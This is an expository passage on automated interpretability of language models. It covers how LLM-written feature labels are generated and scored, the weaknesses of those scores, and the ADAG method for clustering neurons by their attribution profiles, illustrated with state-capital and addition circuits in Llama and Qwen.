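The reply is convincing for questions about whether a particular mechanism exists, but not for questions about how common a mechanism is or whether a model has any mechanism of a certain kind, because those answers depend on graphs that nobody has read.

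## Automatic labelling of single features

Labelling is probably the easiest part of reading a graph to automate, since most of the evidence for a label is text and researchers can reuse a label across prompts. In automated interpretability, a language model writes the labels, and a language model often scores them too. Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable, but nobody can label a dictionary of 30 million features by hand.

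### Writing and scoring a label

The standard method has five steps:

1. Run the model under study over a large collection of texts and record how active each feature is on every token.
2. For each feature, choose some texts on which it is active and mark the active tokens.
3. Give these texts to a second language model, the explainer, and ask for a short description of what they have in common. This is the label.
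4. Give the label and a set of test texts to another language model, the scorer, and ask it to predict where the feature is active.
5. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

The score measures how well the label predicts when the feature is active. It doesn't measure what the feature does to the model's output.

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this approach in 2023, in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They applied it to neurons rather than features. GPT-4 wrote a label for each neuron and then acted as a "simulator", predicting the neuron's activation on every token of a text from the label. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, over all the tokens of all the texts:

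score = Σ (a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ (a − ā)² × Σ (p − p̄)² )

Here a is the actual activation on a token, p is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship.

Scores for neurons were low. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, sampled 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL from OpenAI's published results and found an average score of 0.16. Polysemanticity is one likely reason. Simulation also takes a lot of computation, since the simulator has to predict a number for every token.

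*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced two cheaper scores that use yes-or-no questions. For a detection score, the scorer gets the label and a mixture of texts, and picks out the texts that activate the feature. For a fuzzing score, the scorer gets the label and texts with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. In an example from the fuzzing prompt, the label concerns the tight end position in American football, so marks around "tight end" are correct, and marks around "about" and "men" in a sentence on coaches are incorrect. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5 on both tasks if half of the items are correct.

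A small example, with invented numbers, shows how a detection score works. Suppose that a feature responds to team sports, but the explainer happened to get mostly basketball texts and wrote the label "basketball". The scorer then gets ten texts on which the feature is active and ten on which it is silent. It answers "yes" to the six active texts about basketball and misses four about hockey and volleyball. It also answers "yes" to one silent text that mentions basketball in passing. The results are

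accuracy = (6 + 9) / 20 = 0.75

precision = 6 / 7 ≈ 0.86

recall = 6 / 10 = 0.6

Precision is the fraction of "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the fraction of active texts that the scorer found. High precision with low recall suggests that the label is too narrow.

A label that is too broad is harder to catch. With the label "sport", the scorer would find all ten active texts. It would probably also mark silent texts about golf or tennis as active, but researchers often choose the silent texts at random, so few of them are about sport. The score could therefore be close to 1 even though the label covers many topics that don't activate the feature.

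Comparing the two scores can help identify what is wrong with a label. Kim, Lee and colleagues note in *DECODE* (2026) that a high detection score with a low fuzzing score suggests that the label describes the right context but not which tokens matter.

Researchers compute different metrics from the scorer's answers, so scores with the same name are not always comparable. Some report accuracy, and others report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the scorer rates a random text that activates the feature above a random text that does not. It finds that scores vary mainly because of choices in the labelling and scoring pipeline.

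### Labels from a feature's effect on the output

Activating texts can be a poor guide to output features. Lin designed Neuronpedia's method partly for these "say X" features. The explainer gets three lists: the tokens on which the feature is most active, the tokens immediately after them, and the tokens the feature promotes most. If the tokens in the second list share a pattern, the explainer is told to write a label of the form "say X".

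The instructions also ask for short labels, without padding such as "tokens related to". In one case, this reduced a 23-word label to "sounds". Short labels suit attribution graphs, which have little room for text. Neuronpedia shows these labels by default for layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma-2-2B transcoders. Lin warns that the method might miss subtle patterns that extend over longer texts, because it relies heavily on lists of tokens. The evidence for the method is a set of individual examples, with no scores for a larger sample.

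Features can also be labelled without activating texts or an explainer. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use a feature's decoder vector and the model's weights to calculate which tokens it promotes. They count the feature as "semantic" if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. A feature whose top tokens include "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen" counts as semantic, and the list of top tokens serves as its label.

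About a quarter of the features in sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B passed. The share was high in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share was almost zero in early layers and over 50% in the last. The exact shares mean little, because Liu and Deng set the cut-off for each test so that half of the features at one chosen layer would pass. The pattern across layers is more reliable, since it hardly changed with other cut-offs.

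They then checked whether these features affect the model's output as predicted. They removed 100 semantic features per layer, one at a time, and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token. For comparison, they also removed a non-semantic feature of similar magnitude that was active at the same layer and position. Across 16 sets of tests, removing the semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for non-semantic ones.

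This is good evidence for the quarter of features that pass, but most features need another kind of label. Comparing a feature's encoder vector with the token embeddings can show which input tokens activate it. In Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for many early features but for very few after the first third of the model. Neither approach works well for features in the middle layers, which people also find hardest to label.

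### Generating a label from the decoder vector

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, train a language model to turn a feature's decoder vector into a label. The paper, from August 2026, uses Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters. The model gets the same prompt for every feature, which asks it to name a concept. At a chosen layer, a program adds the feature's decoder vector v to the model's internal representation of the last four tokens of the prompt:

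h′ = h + α × n × v / |v|

Here h is the representation before the change, n is the average length of these representations, and α, normally 0.2, sets the strength. The later layers then process the altered representations, and the model writes a few words. Training changes only the layers after the injection point, so the decoder vector keeps its original meaning at that point.

The training data are features paired with labels from Neuronpedia, and good pairs were hard to find. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 randomly chosen features from one layer of the 27-billion-parameter model. For 155 of them, the texts that activated the feature most strongly showed no sufficiently coherent pattern. The existing label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, or 11.5% of the whole sample. They therefore used another language model to filter the pairs by how consistent the texts were and how well the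 label fitted them.

The main test compared the generated labels with Neuronpedia's labels for features that the model had not seen in training. A language model judged whether the two labels agreed. The best version, trained on 48,000 pairs from layer 16, produced labels that agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% of a random sample of 1,000 filtered features. Agreement was less than 2% before training and 36% after training on 1,500 pairs.

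Agreement was much higher, at 80.5%, for 200 features near the start of the dictionary that had passed a stricter filter. These features tend to be broader because the dictionary has a Matryoshka design. Agreement was 56% for a random sample that passed the same filter. With 12,000 training pairs, agreement on the first kind of sample fell from 48% at layer 16 to about 25% at layer 53.

These figures are generous in some respects. The judge accepted labels if one was a subset of the other or if they had a strong direct association. The filter also removed the features with the least coherent texts, which, judging by the manual inspection, make up most of a typical sample. But disagreement doesn't always mean the new label is worse. Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer labels it "forever", and the token with the highest activation is consistently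 "forever".

The method saves work because researchers don't have to collect activating texts for each new dictionary. The trained model also worked on a smaller dictionary for the same layer, with 64% agreement on a random sample. An adapter that translates vectors between models allowed the 27-billion-parameter model to label features of smaller models. Agreement was 18% for the 1-billion-parameter model and 33% for the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 18% and 38% for versions trained on those models directly.

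Labels generated this way still depend on activating texts, because the training labels came from them. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may inherit errors from those labels. They tested only sparse autoencoders. Extending the method to per-layer transcoders looks straightforward, but a CLT feature has several decoder vectors, and it isn't obvious which one to use.

When the researchers injected two decoder vectors at once, the output sometimes combined their meanings. For example, the vectors for fatigue and deadlines together produced "deadlines and exhaustion". This method might also work for labelling whole groups of features.

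### Agents that test rival labels

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, a system that automatically tests labels on new prompts. InterpAgent keeps several candidate labels for a feature. For each label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar prompts that should not, then runs them through the model under study.

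The system then scores each label on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing, the similarity between the label and the activating texts, and the difference in activation between the two sets of prompts. It ranks the labels on each measure and averages the ranks. The agent looks at where the best labels did badly, proposes new ones and repeats the process. If two labels with different meanings do about equally well, the system reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic.

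The original label for one feature was about "knowledge and understanding expressions" in technology and troubleshooting. All four revised labels added that the texts were in informal French. For another feature, labels about code and equations remained competitive with labels about scientific and medical terms, and the system flagged the feature as polysemantic.

The quantitative results are less convincing. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared one label written in a single attempt with the labels from up to four rounds of revision, and counted how often each ranked first:

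| Model that wrote the labels | Features | Original label ranked first | A revised label ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

They take this as consistent evidence that revision helps. But if a feature has one original label and four revised ones, all equally good, a revised label will rank first 80% of the time by chance. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to this figure, and GPT-4o mini's original label won more often than expected by chance. If the process often stopped before the fourth round, there would be fewer revised labels, and the original would win somewhat more often by chance. Even so, these win rates alone don't show that the revised labels are better. A fairer test would compare only the original and final labels, using texts that weren't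 used in the revision.

The design still has an advantage over a single attempt, because someone who doubts a label can read the prompts the agent tried and the activations they produced. But the tests are only as good as the prompts the agent can write. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando say that agents are generally worse at writing them for abstract and context-dependent features, which are also the features that most need testing.

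### What labelling costs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) used the method of Paulo and colleagues to label and score 540 features of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. The labels cost about $5, or a little under one cent each. With scoring, the total was about $50, or about nine cents per feature.

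At the same rates, the cost for the 30 million features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku would be

labels only: $5 / 540 × 30,000,000 ≈ $280,000

labels and scores: $50 / 540 × 30,000,000 ≈ $2.8 million

This estimate is calculated from one small study, and the true cost would depend on the language models used and the number and length of the texts. It also leaves out the cost of the computing needed to find activating texts for 30 million features. Even so, the labels would be cheap, at about 56 cents for each of the 500,000 hours that people would need at one minute per feature.

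Reading a single graph requires far fewer labels. Labelling a graph with 300 different features would cost about $3, or $28 with scores. Scoring makes up 90% of the total, so researchers evaluating a whole dictionary have a reason to score only a sample of its features. An agent like InterpAgent would cost more per feature because it writes, tests and revises several labels.

The labels from this study were of fairly typical quality. The median accuracy was 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. Average precision was 0.85 and average recall was 0.64, so, as in the basketball example, the labels seem to have been too narrow more often than too broad.

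A label can also score well and still omit something important. Andrylie and colleagues had selected these features because each was active mainly in one language. The labels they show for two English features describe things like "conversational and narrative fragments" and structural elements of formal writing, but neither mentions English. If nearly all the texts the explainer received were in English, the language may not have stood out.

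### High scores on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high label scores show that a sparse autoencoder has found something the model learned. They trained autoencoders on open Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights, which can't have learned anything from text. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 features from each autoencoder.

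For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The gap was clearer for small models such as Pythia-70M, where the randomised versions scored relatively low. As a control, the researchers replaced every token embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so that the same token had a different embedding each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

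The control suggests an explanation. A model with random weights still treats the same token similarly each time, so an autoencoder can learn a feature that is active only on the word "station". The label "station" is accurate and easy to score, but it describes the input text rather than anything the model learned to do with it.

To check this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

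entropy = −Σ (over tokens t) q(t) × ln q(t)

Here q(t) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. The entropy is 0 for a feature that is active on only one token, and about 2.1 for one whose activation is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

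One reply to this criticism is that the scores are meant to measure whether a label fits a feature, and a label can fit a simple feature well. Heap and colleagues note that a random network still carries out a basic form of computation, which the autoencoder might be describing faithfully. The scores become misleading when researchers use a high average as evidence that a dictionary has captured learned computation. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing the results with those from a randomised model and measuring how abstract the features are.

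### Scoring without the label

In a paper from October 2026, Chen asks whether it is possible to get a good score without reading the label. He or she analyses 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 randomly chosen features from one layer of GPT-2 small. Each text is 17 tokens long, and the pipeline cuts the active texts so that the strongest activation is in the middle. In 91.3% of the active texts, the peak is on the ninth token.

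The marks on active texts therefore almost always include the ninth token, while those on silent texts almost never do. Chen tested a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark and ignores both the label and the words. Its accuracy, averaged over active and silent texts, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

The stored runs don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct this from the pipeline's code. If the marks on silent texts were at random positions, the rule would score only 0.880, which is not reliably better than the language models. A second shortcut, which only counts the marks, doesn't depend on their positions. It scored 0.969, as silent texts had an average of 3.6 marks and active texts 1.9.

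OpenAI's simulation score has a different weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's activations are 0, 0, 8, 0 on one text and 0, 0, 0, 0 on another. A simulator that predicts 1 for every token of the first text and 0 for every token of the second has no idea which word matters. Its correlation is still

4 / √(56 × 2) ≈ 0.38

OpenAI's files list the five texts with the strongest activations first. A rule that predicts activity on every token of those five texts scores 0.227 over the 400 neurons, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4. GPT-4 did not have access to this order, so it can't have used the shortcut. The comparison still shows that a correlation of 0.16 is weak evidence that a simulator can identify the right tokens.

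Chen found a related problem in delphi, the open-source software that grew out of Paulo and colleagues' work. For each feature, 10 of the 50 test texts had also been given to the explainer, so the test was not entirely independent of the label.

It is less clear whether these flaws led to wrong conclusions. The language models rarely followed the ninth-token rule when it disagreed with the correct answer, but there were only 16 such items for each model. Chen also used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, to rescore 49 features on new texts, cut so that the peak could appear anywhere. Jev's average correlation fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but features that had scored well on the old texts generally scored well on the new ones too (rank correlation 0.73). The new set also had longer texts and more silent ones, so the change in position may not explain the whole drop.

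When Chen shuffled the labels so that each feature had the wrong one, Jev's score on the new texts fell to 0.013. The score of an open model with 8 billion parameters fell similarly, from 0.194 to 0.019. This is fairly strong evidence that the labels contain information about the features, even if the published scores exaggerate how much.

Chen recommends cutting texts at random positions and choosing the marks on silent texts in the same way as on active ones, though the paper derives the second remedy without testing it. Researchers should also report the best score a rule can get without the label. A fuzzing score of 0.84 looks good beside the 0.5 expected from guessing, but much less so if a rule without the label scores 0.98.

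### Failures the scores miss

A low score can mean that the explainer wrote a bad label for a good feature, or that the feature has no clear meaning. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, an interactive tool that helps people tell these cases apart. In their November 2026 paper, three interpretability researchers used it on all 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B. For each feature, they could see 20 activating texts, labels from three language models, and detection, fuzzing and similarity scores for each label.

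The researchers sorted features into five categories:

- Well-explained: the labels match the pattern in the activating texts.
- Missed syntax: the labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix.
- Missed context: the labels omit a shared topic or tone.
- Noisy activation: the texts have no coherent pattern, so no label would fit.
- Incoherent splitting: two features divide one concept along an arbitrary line.

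Each researcher labelled 138 to 168 items by hand in about two hours, and a classifier extended their judgements to the remaining features. It classed 45% to 51% of all features as well explained and 43% to 46% as noisy activation. If these figures are roughly right, better explainers would fix only a small fraction of the failures, because most of the failing features have no clear pattern to describe.

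Incoherent splitting was rare, but it is the failure label scores detect least well. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while another was active only on "state". Both labels were accurate, so a researcher found the problem only by comparing the two features and seeing that the first covered every "sta" word except "state".

Kim and colleagues also tested how well the scores could sort features without human help. For reference, one of them categorised 233 features with assistance from Claude Opus 4.8. A rule based on the label scores and the similarity between features identified only 10% of the noisy features and classified 58% of them as well-explained. The three researchers, with the classifier extending their results, identified between 67% and 87% of the noisy features.

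The researchers did less well on the other categories. On a measure that weights all five categories equally (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect), the automatic rule scored 0.36 and the individual researchers scored between 0.37 and 0.41. The researchers' hand labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's extensions of them scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Combining all three researchers' results raised the score to 0.62. The reference set consists mostly of features that the tool had selected because they were difficult or informative, so these figures may understate the classifier's accuracy on ordinary features. The reference answers also reflect one author's interpretation.

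Agreement between language models can mislead people too. One researcher habitually read the phrases that several explainers' labels shared before looking at the texts. For one feature the phrase was "missing", and the researcher rejected the labels after finding few texts that matched it. On looking more closely, the researcher saw that the texts expressed the same idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision. This happened with three features. The two researchers who examined the texts first did not have this problem, so Kim and colleagues recommend showing people the evidence before the labels.

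DECODE estimates that about half of the features have good labels, far more than the 11.5% that Meng and colleagues found by hand. The two studies used different models and dictionaries, and DECODE's users could choose among three labels, while Meng and colleagues checked one. DECODE also included weaker activations among its example texts, and most of its total comes from a classifier with poor accuracy. Neither study covered the features that remain in a pruned attribution graph, and nobody has shown whether those are easier or harder to label than the rest.

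## Automatic grouping from causal attributions

Even with good labels for single features, researchers must still decide which features belong together, and Ameisen and colleagues found no clustering method that covered the groupings they needed. ADAG, a system that Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann presented in April 2026, measures which input tokens drive each feature on a set of prompts and which output tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then groups features that are similar on both measures. Language models write the labels only after the groups are formed.

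Friedman and Song note in *Circuit-Diff* (2026) that this procedure would work with any kind of feature, but its published demonstrations use a model's own MLP neurons.

### What local descriptions leave out

Activating texts and lists of promoted tokens describe a feature only where it is active. A neuron active on "Dallas" may matter mainly for an answer several tokens later, which neither kind of evidence would show. ADAG is designed to avoid this locality bias.

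Measurements on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct suggest that the bias matters most in early layers, where the neurons that contribute most to an output token tend to be further back in the text. Neurons in late layers also depend on distant tokens, but less informatively, since most of their attribution goes to the special token that marks the beginning of the text. The researchers suspect a connection with attention sinks, which are positions that attract a lot of attention whatever the text is about.

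*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same four people, describes a neuron in layer 23 whose automatic label covers where it is active but not what effect it has. The label concerns the word "is" in text about state capitals. On 50 questions about state capitals, changing only this neuron's activation switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of cases.

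### Tracing circuits of neurons

ADAG builds its graphs with a faster version of the method from that earlier paper. Like Anthropic's local replacement model, it holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on the prompt. It has no transcoder to handle the MLP layers, so it also fixes the nonlinear factor inside each neuron.

One complication remains. In Llama, a neuron's activation is the product of two quantities that both depend on the input. Multiplying the input by the gradient, which is the usual way to attribute an effect, then counts everything twice. If both quantities equal x, the activation is x², its gradient is 2x, and

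input × gradient = x × 2x = 2x²

The method therefore halves the gradient at every such product. With this correction, the attributions at each layer add up to the output logit, so we can read a neuron's score as a share of the output. Arora and colleagues keep a neuron if its score is at least 0.5% of the total for the five most likely tokens. They also exclude 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset at many token positions.

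They object that Anthropic, when comparing neurons with transcoders, set weak activations to zero and never tested the simpler option of replacing the transcoder features with all the neurons. In their own tests, the model had to choose a singular or plural verb to match a subject. A circuit of about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, about as well as a circuit of sparse autoencoder features.

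A small number of neurons can account for a behaviour, but a person may still be unable to interpret them. One neuron in these tests has negative activations on plural subjects in English and, less cleanly, positive activations on what seem to be plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons, picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and sorted those by hand into six groups. They conclude that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs a principled way to cluster them.

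### Attribution profiles

ADAG describes each neuron on each prompt by two lists of numbers, which together form its attribution profile. The first list, the input attribution, has one entry for each token of the prompt and measures how much that token contributes to the neuron's activation. The second, the output contribution, has one entry for each candidate output token and measures how much the neuron adds to that token's logit:

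input attribution of token t = Σ (over entries d) e(t, d) × ∂a/∂e(t, d)

output contribution to token k = a × ∂logit(k)/∂a

Here a is the neuron's activation, e(t, d) is entry d of the embedding of token t, and the gradients come from the linearised model. The output contribution is essentially the score used to choose which neurons enter the circuit, calculated separately for each output token.

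Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron has an activation of 2 and the gradient of the "Austin" logit with respect to that activation is 0.4. The neuron's contribution to "Austin" is the product, 0.8. A second neuron with an activation of −2 and a gradient of −0.4 also contributes 0.8. The profiles treat the two alike, which is sensible because both push the model towards "Austin".

The input list leaves out the token at the beginning of the text, which would otherwise dominate the profiles of late neurons. But if a neuron gets 80% of its input from that token, ADAG compares it with others on only the remaining 20%, which may be unrepresentative. The comparison uses only the direction of the list and ignores its size, so a small remainder counts as much as a large one.

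### Keeping opposed effects apart

To compare two neurons, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity of their input lists and of their output lists, which is 0 if two lists have nothing in common and negative if they are opposed. ADAG sets negative values to zero, takes the harmonic mean of the two, and averages the result over the prompts:

similarity(i, j) = (1/N) × Σ (over prompts) 2 × I × O / (I + O)

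where N is the number of prompts, and I and O are the input and output similarities after negative values have become zero. If both are zero, so is the result.

The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. For example, the late feature that is active before the word "Austin" but suppresses it might have almost the same input attribution as a feature that promotes "Austin". If their input similarity is 0.9 and their output similarity is −0.2, the harmonic measure gives 0, whereas a plain average gives 0.35, which might be enough to put them in one group.

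The table uses invented similarities on a single prompt to compare the measure with two alternatives that the researchers tested. Clustering requires nonnegative values, so one alternative shifts and rescales the plain average to lie between 0 and 1.

| Input similarity | Output similarity | Plain average | Rescaled average | Harmonic measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
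| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Because of the rescaling, two neurons with nothing in common get a similarity of 0.5 (last row), so every neuron is somewhat similar to almost every other.

The harmonic measure doesn't rule out mixed groups entirely. Averaging over prompts can hide a conflict, since a pair that scores 0.8 on one prompt and 0 on another still averages 0.4. Two neurons can also end up in the same group because each resembles a third.

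### Forming the clusters

ADAG passes the similarities to a standard algorithm called spectral clustering, which treats them as the weights of a network. Let A be the matrix of similarities and D the diagonal matrix that contains each neuron's total similarity to the others. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Calculate the normalised Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix.
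2. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues.
3. Use each neuron's entries in these vectors as its coordinates in a space of k dimensions.
4. Sort the neurons into k clusters according to which ones are close together in this space.

If the network consisted of k pieces with no links between them, the neurons of each piece would lie along a single line in the new space, and the fourth step would be trivial. Real networks have weak links between pieces, which make the groups less distinct. Normalising by D makes the algorithm less likely to split off a single poorly connected neuron as a cluster.

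The researchers judged the clusters by three criteria, which in effect propose what a good supernode is. The clusters should be fairly balanced in size, their members should resemble one another more than they resemble features outside the cluster, and few pairs within a cluster should have opposed output contributions. The last criterion makes Ameisen and colleagues' preference for consistent signs measurable, but it doesn't cover their other preference, that members promote each other.

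For the second criterion, they used the silhouette score. If w is a neuron's average distance from the rest of its own cluster and n its average distance from the nearest other cluster, the score is

silhouette = (n − w) / max(n, w)

A neuron with w = 0.2 and n = 0.8 scores 0.75 and clearly belongs in its cluster. A neuron with w = 0.45 and n = 0.5 scores only 0.1 and would fit almost as well in the other one.

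The harmonic measure produced the lowest share of opposed pairs among the versions tested, including one with an unnormalised Laplacian (D − A). The researchers describe its clusters as balanced and cohesive, but the silhouette scores were low, so the clusters are cohesive mainly relative to the alternatives. Many neurons are probably near the border between clusters, and a slightly different set of prompts could move them to another cluster.

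The researchers also chose the number of clusters themselves, using 64 for the questions about capitals and 256 for addition problems. Fewer clusters might merge "Texas" with neighbouring states, while more might split it into groups that do nearly the same thing.

ADAG also has to put every neuron into a cluster, whereas the people who grouped the Dallas circuit by hand left 234 of its 257 neurons ungrouped. It uses one clustering for a whole dataset, so two neurons grouped together on one question stay together on all of them. This loses some of the flexibility that makes supernodes useful on a particular prompt, but it lets a researcher follow the same cluster from question to question, which is difficult when someone has drawn the groups separately for each graph.

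### Human and machine labels for groups

ADAG generates two descriptions of each cluster. One covers the input tokens that drive the cluster, and the other covers the output tokens it affects. ADAG uses an explainer and a simulator, as in automatic labelling of single features, but applies them to the profiles. On the output side, for example, the simulator uses a description to predict, on a scale from −10 to 10, how strongly the cluster promotes or suppresses each continuation of a question. Another language model then condenses both descriptions into a label of one to three words. If the cluster mainly suppresses something, the label takes a form such as "not[southern capitals]".

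To compare these descriptions with human ones, the researchers used eight hand-made groups for the Dallas question. An expert wrote descriptions from the same information that the explainer received, and the simulator scored both:

| Group | Input, machine | Input, human | Output, machine | Output, human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dallas | 0.941 | 0.784 | 0.946 | 0.610 |
| Texas | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.951 |
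| state | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.810 | 0.477 |
| capital | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.828 | 0.792 |
| location | 0.771 | 0.618 | 0.739 | 0.579 |
| say a capital | 0.797 | 0.853 | 0.727 | 0.518 |
| say a location | 0.465 | 0.545 | 0.846 | 0.656 |
| say Austin | 0.437 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Mean | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.648 |

For inputs, the averages are nearly equal. The human did better on four groups, including all three "say" groups, and the machine did better on the other four. For outputs, the machine did better on seven groups and tied on "say Austin". The researchers conclude that the machine is about as good as a person at describing inputs and far better at describing outputs.

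The second conclusion is too strong for this test, because the machine's figures are the best of 20 attempts, while the human's descriptions were not selected this way. If the scores of repeated attempts were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 20 would average about 0.19 above a typical attempt, which is more than the 0.16 gap between the output means. The true spread may be smaller, which would shrink this advantage.

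A language model also does the scoring, and another model's detailed descriptions may be easier for it to use than a person's. The hand-made groups are also an easy test, because people picked their neurons partly for having meaningful descriptions. The result is good evidence that a model can describe a clear group well enough for another model to predict the group's behaviour, but weaker evidence that it can do so for the less tidy groups that clustering produces.

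Friedman and Song object more broadly that although ADAG replaces the evidence used for grouping, language models still produce and score its labels. The researchers believe that some step has to translate a model's internals into human language, and that language models will be essential for it even if reverse engineering succeeds. Also, because ADAG groups neurons before labeling them, a bad label may mislead a reader but can't put a neuron in the wrong group. Researchers can still test the group by steering it.

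Some of the descriptions are bad. The input description for the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" includes "hard drinks" among its examples of locations. The paper's appendix also lists two sets of short labels for what appear to be the same 64 clusters, and they do not always match. One cluster is "Los Angeles California" in one list and "state tokens" in the other, so it is unclear from the labels whether the cluster matters for one state or for all of them.

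### The Dallas question on Llama

The researchers then ran the whole system on the questions about capitals. For the question about Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally answers "Austin" with 96.5% probability. The researchers removed one cluster at a time by setting its neurons' activations to zero.

Removing most clusters made little difference, and many had labels about other states. But removing "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. It still identified the state but no longer went on to the capital. Removing "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. Removing "not[southern capitals]" raised "Austin" slightly, to 98.4%.

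These effects fit the labels, and the researchers obtained them without anyone choosing or naming a group. Setting activations to zero is a milder intervention than multiplying them by negative factors, which Anthropic's researchers needed to do for the same kind of test.

The clusters do not exactly match the hand-made groups. People had put the neurons for Dallas and Texas in separate groups, but ADAG has a single "Dallas Texas" cluster. This is probably because a profile records only where a neuron's input begins and where its effect ends up. A Dallas neuron and a Texas neuron both trace back to the word "Dallas" and both lead to "Austin", so their profiles can be similar even if one neuron activates the other. If so, ADAG will tend to merge successive steps along a single path. Comparing the edges between the neurons could separate them, but the profile does not include those edges.

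The same clusters can be tested on other questions, which gives a stricter check of their labels:

| Correct answer | Cluster removed | Main answers afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sacramento | capital city first token | California 87.1% |
| Sacramento | Los Angeles California | Sacramento 89.1%, "Los" 7.3% |
| Atlanta | capital city first token | Georgia 96.5% |
| Atlanta | Georgia Savannah | Georgia 75.8%, Atlanta 5.5% |
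| Atlanta | state name bias | Atlanta 43.6%, Georgia 34.0% |
| Atlanta | not[southern capitals] | Georgia 72.3%, Atlanta 26.6% |

"Capital city first token" has the same effect on all three questions, so its role seems to be general. The clusters for particular states have less consistent effects. Removing the one for Dallas and Texas almost halved the probability of the right answer, but removing the one for Los Angeles and California hardly changed it.

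The Atlanta question is informative because Llama tends to get it wrong. For most clusters, when that cluster alone was removed, Llama still preferred "Georgia" and gave "Atlanta" a probability of about a third or less. Removing "state name bias" made "Atlanta" the top answer, as expected from its label. The label "Not[southern capitals]" was less accurate. If that cluster only suppressed southern capitals, removing it should have helped "Atlanta", but "Georgia" stayed well ahead. The cluster's longer description explains why. The cluster suppresses the names of states as well as capitals, and the short label leaves out the states.

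### A larger model and addition

The researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen3 32B, a model with about four times as many parameters, and found a cleaner circuit. Removing a cluster labelled "Austin Dallas capital" reduced "Austin" from nearly 100% to 2.6%. Removing "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced it to 1.0%, and the model gave fragments such as "City" or repeated "Dallas". The researchers describe this second cluster as a broad one for capitals, so its label is much too narrow. A reader who saw only the label would have no reason to expect the cluster to matter for Austin.

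They also used the system to study addition, where the correct structure is easier to check. They traced circuits for 10,000 addition problems on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which took about six hours on four H100 processors, or roughly nine seconds of processor time per problem. For each cluster, they plotted the attribution on every problem, with one addend on each axis. These plots are stronger evidence than the labels because they show which problems each cluster contributes to. A cluster labelled "sums near 42" was active mainly when the sum was near 40 or 140. Another was active when the sum was even.

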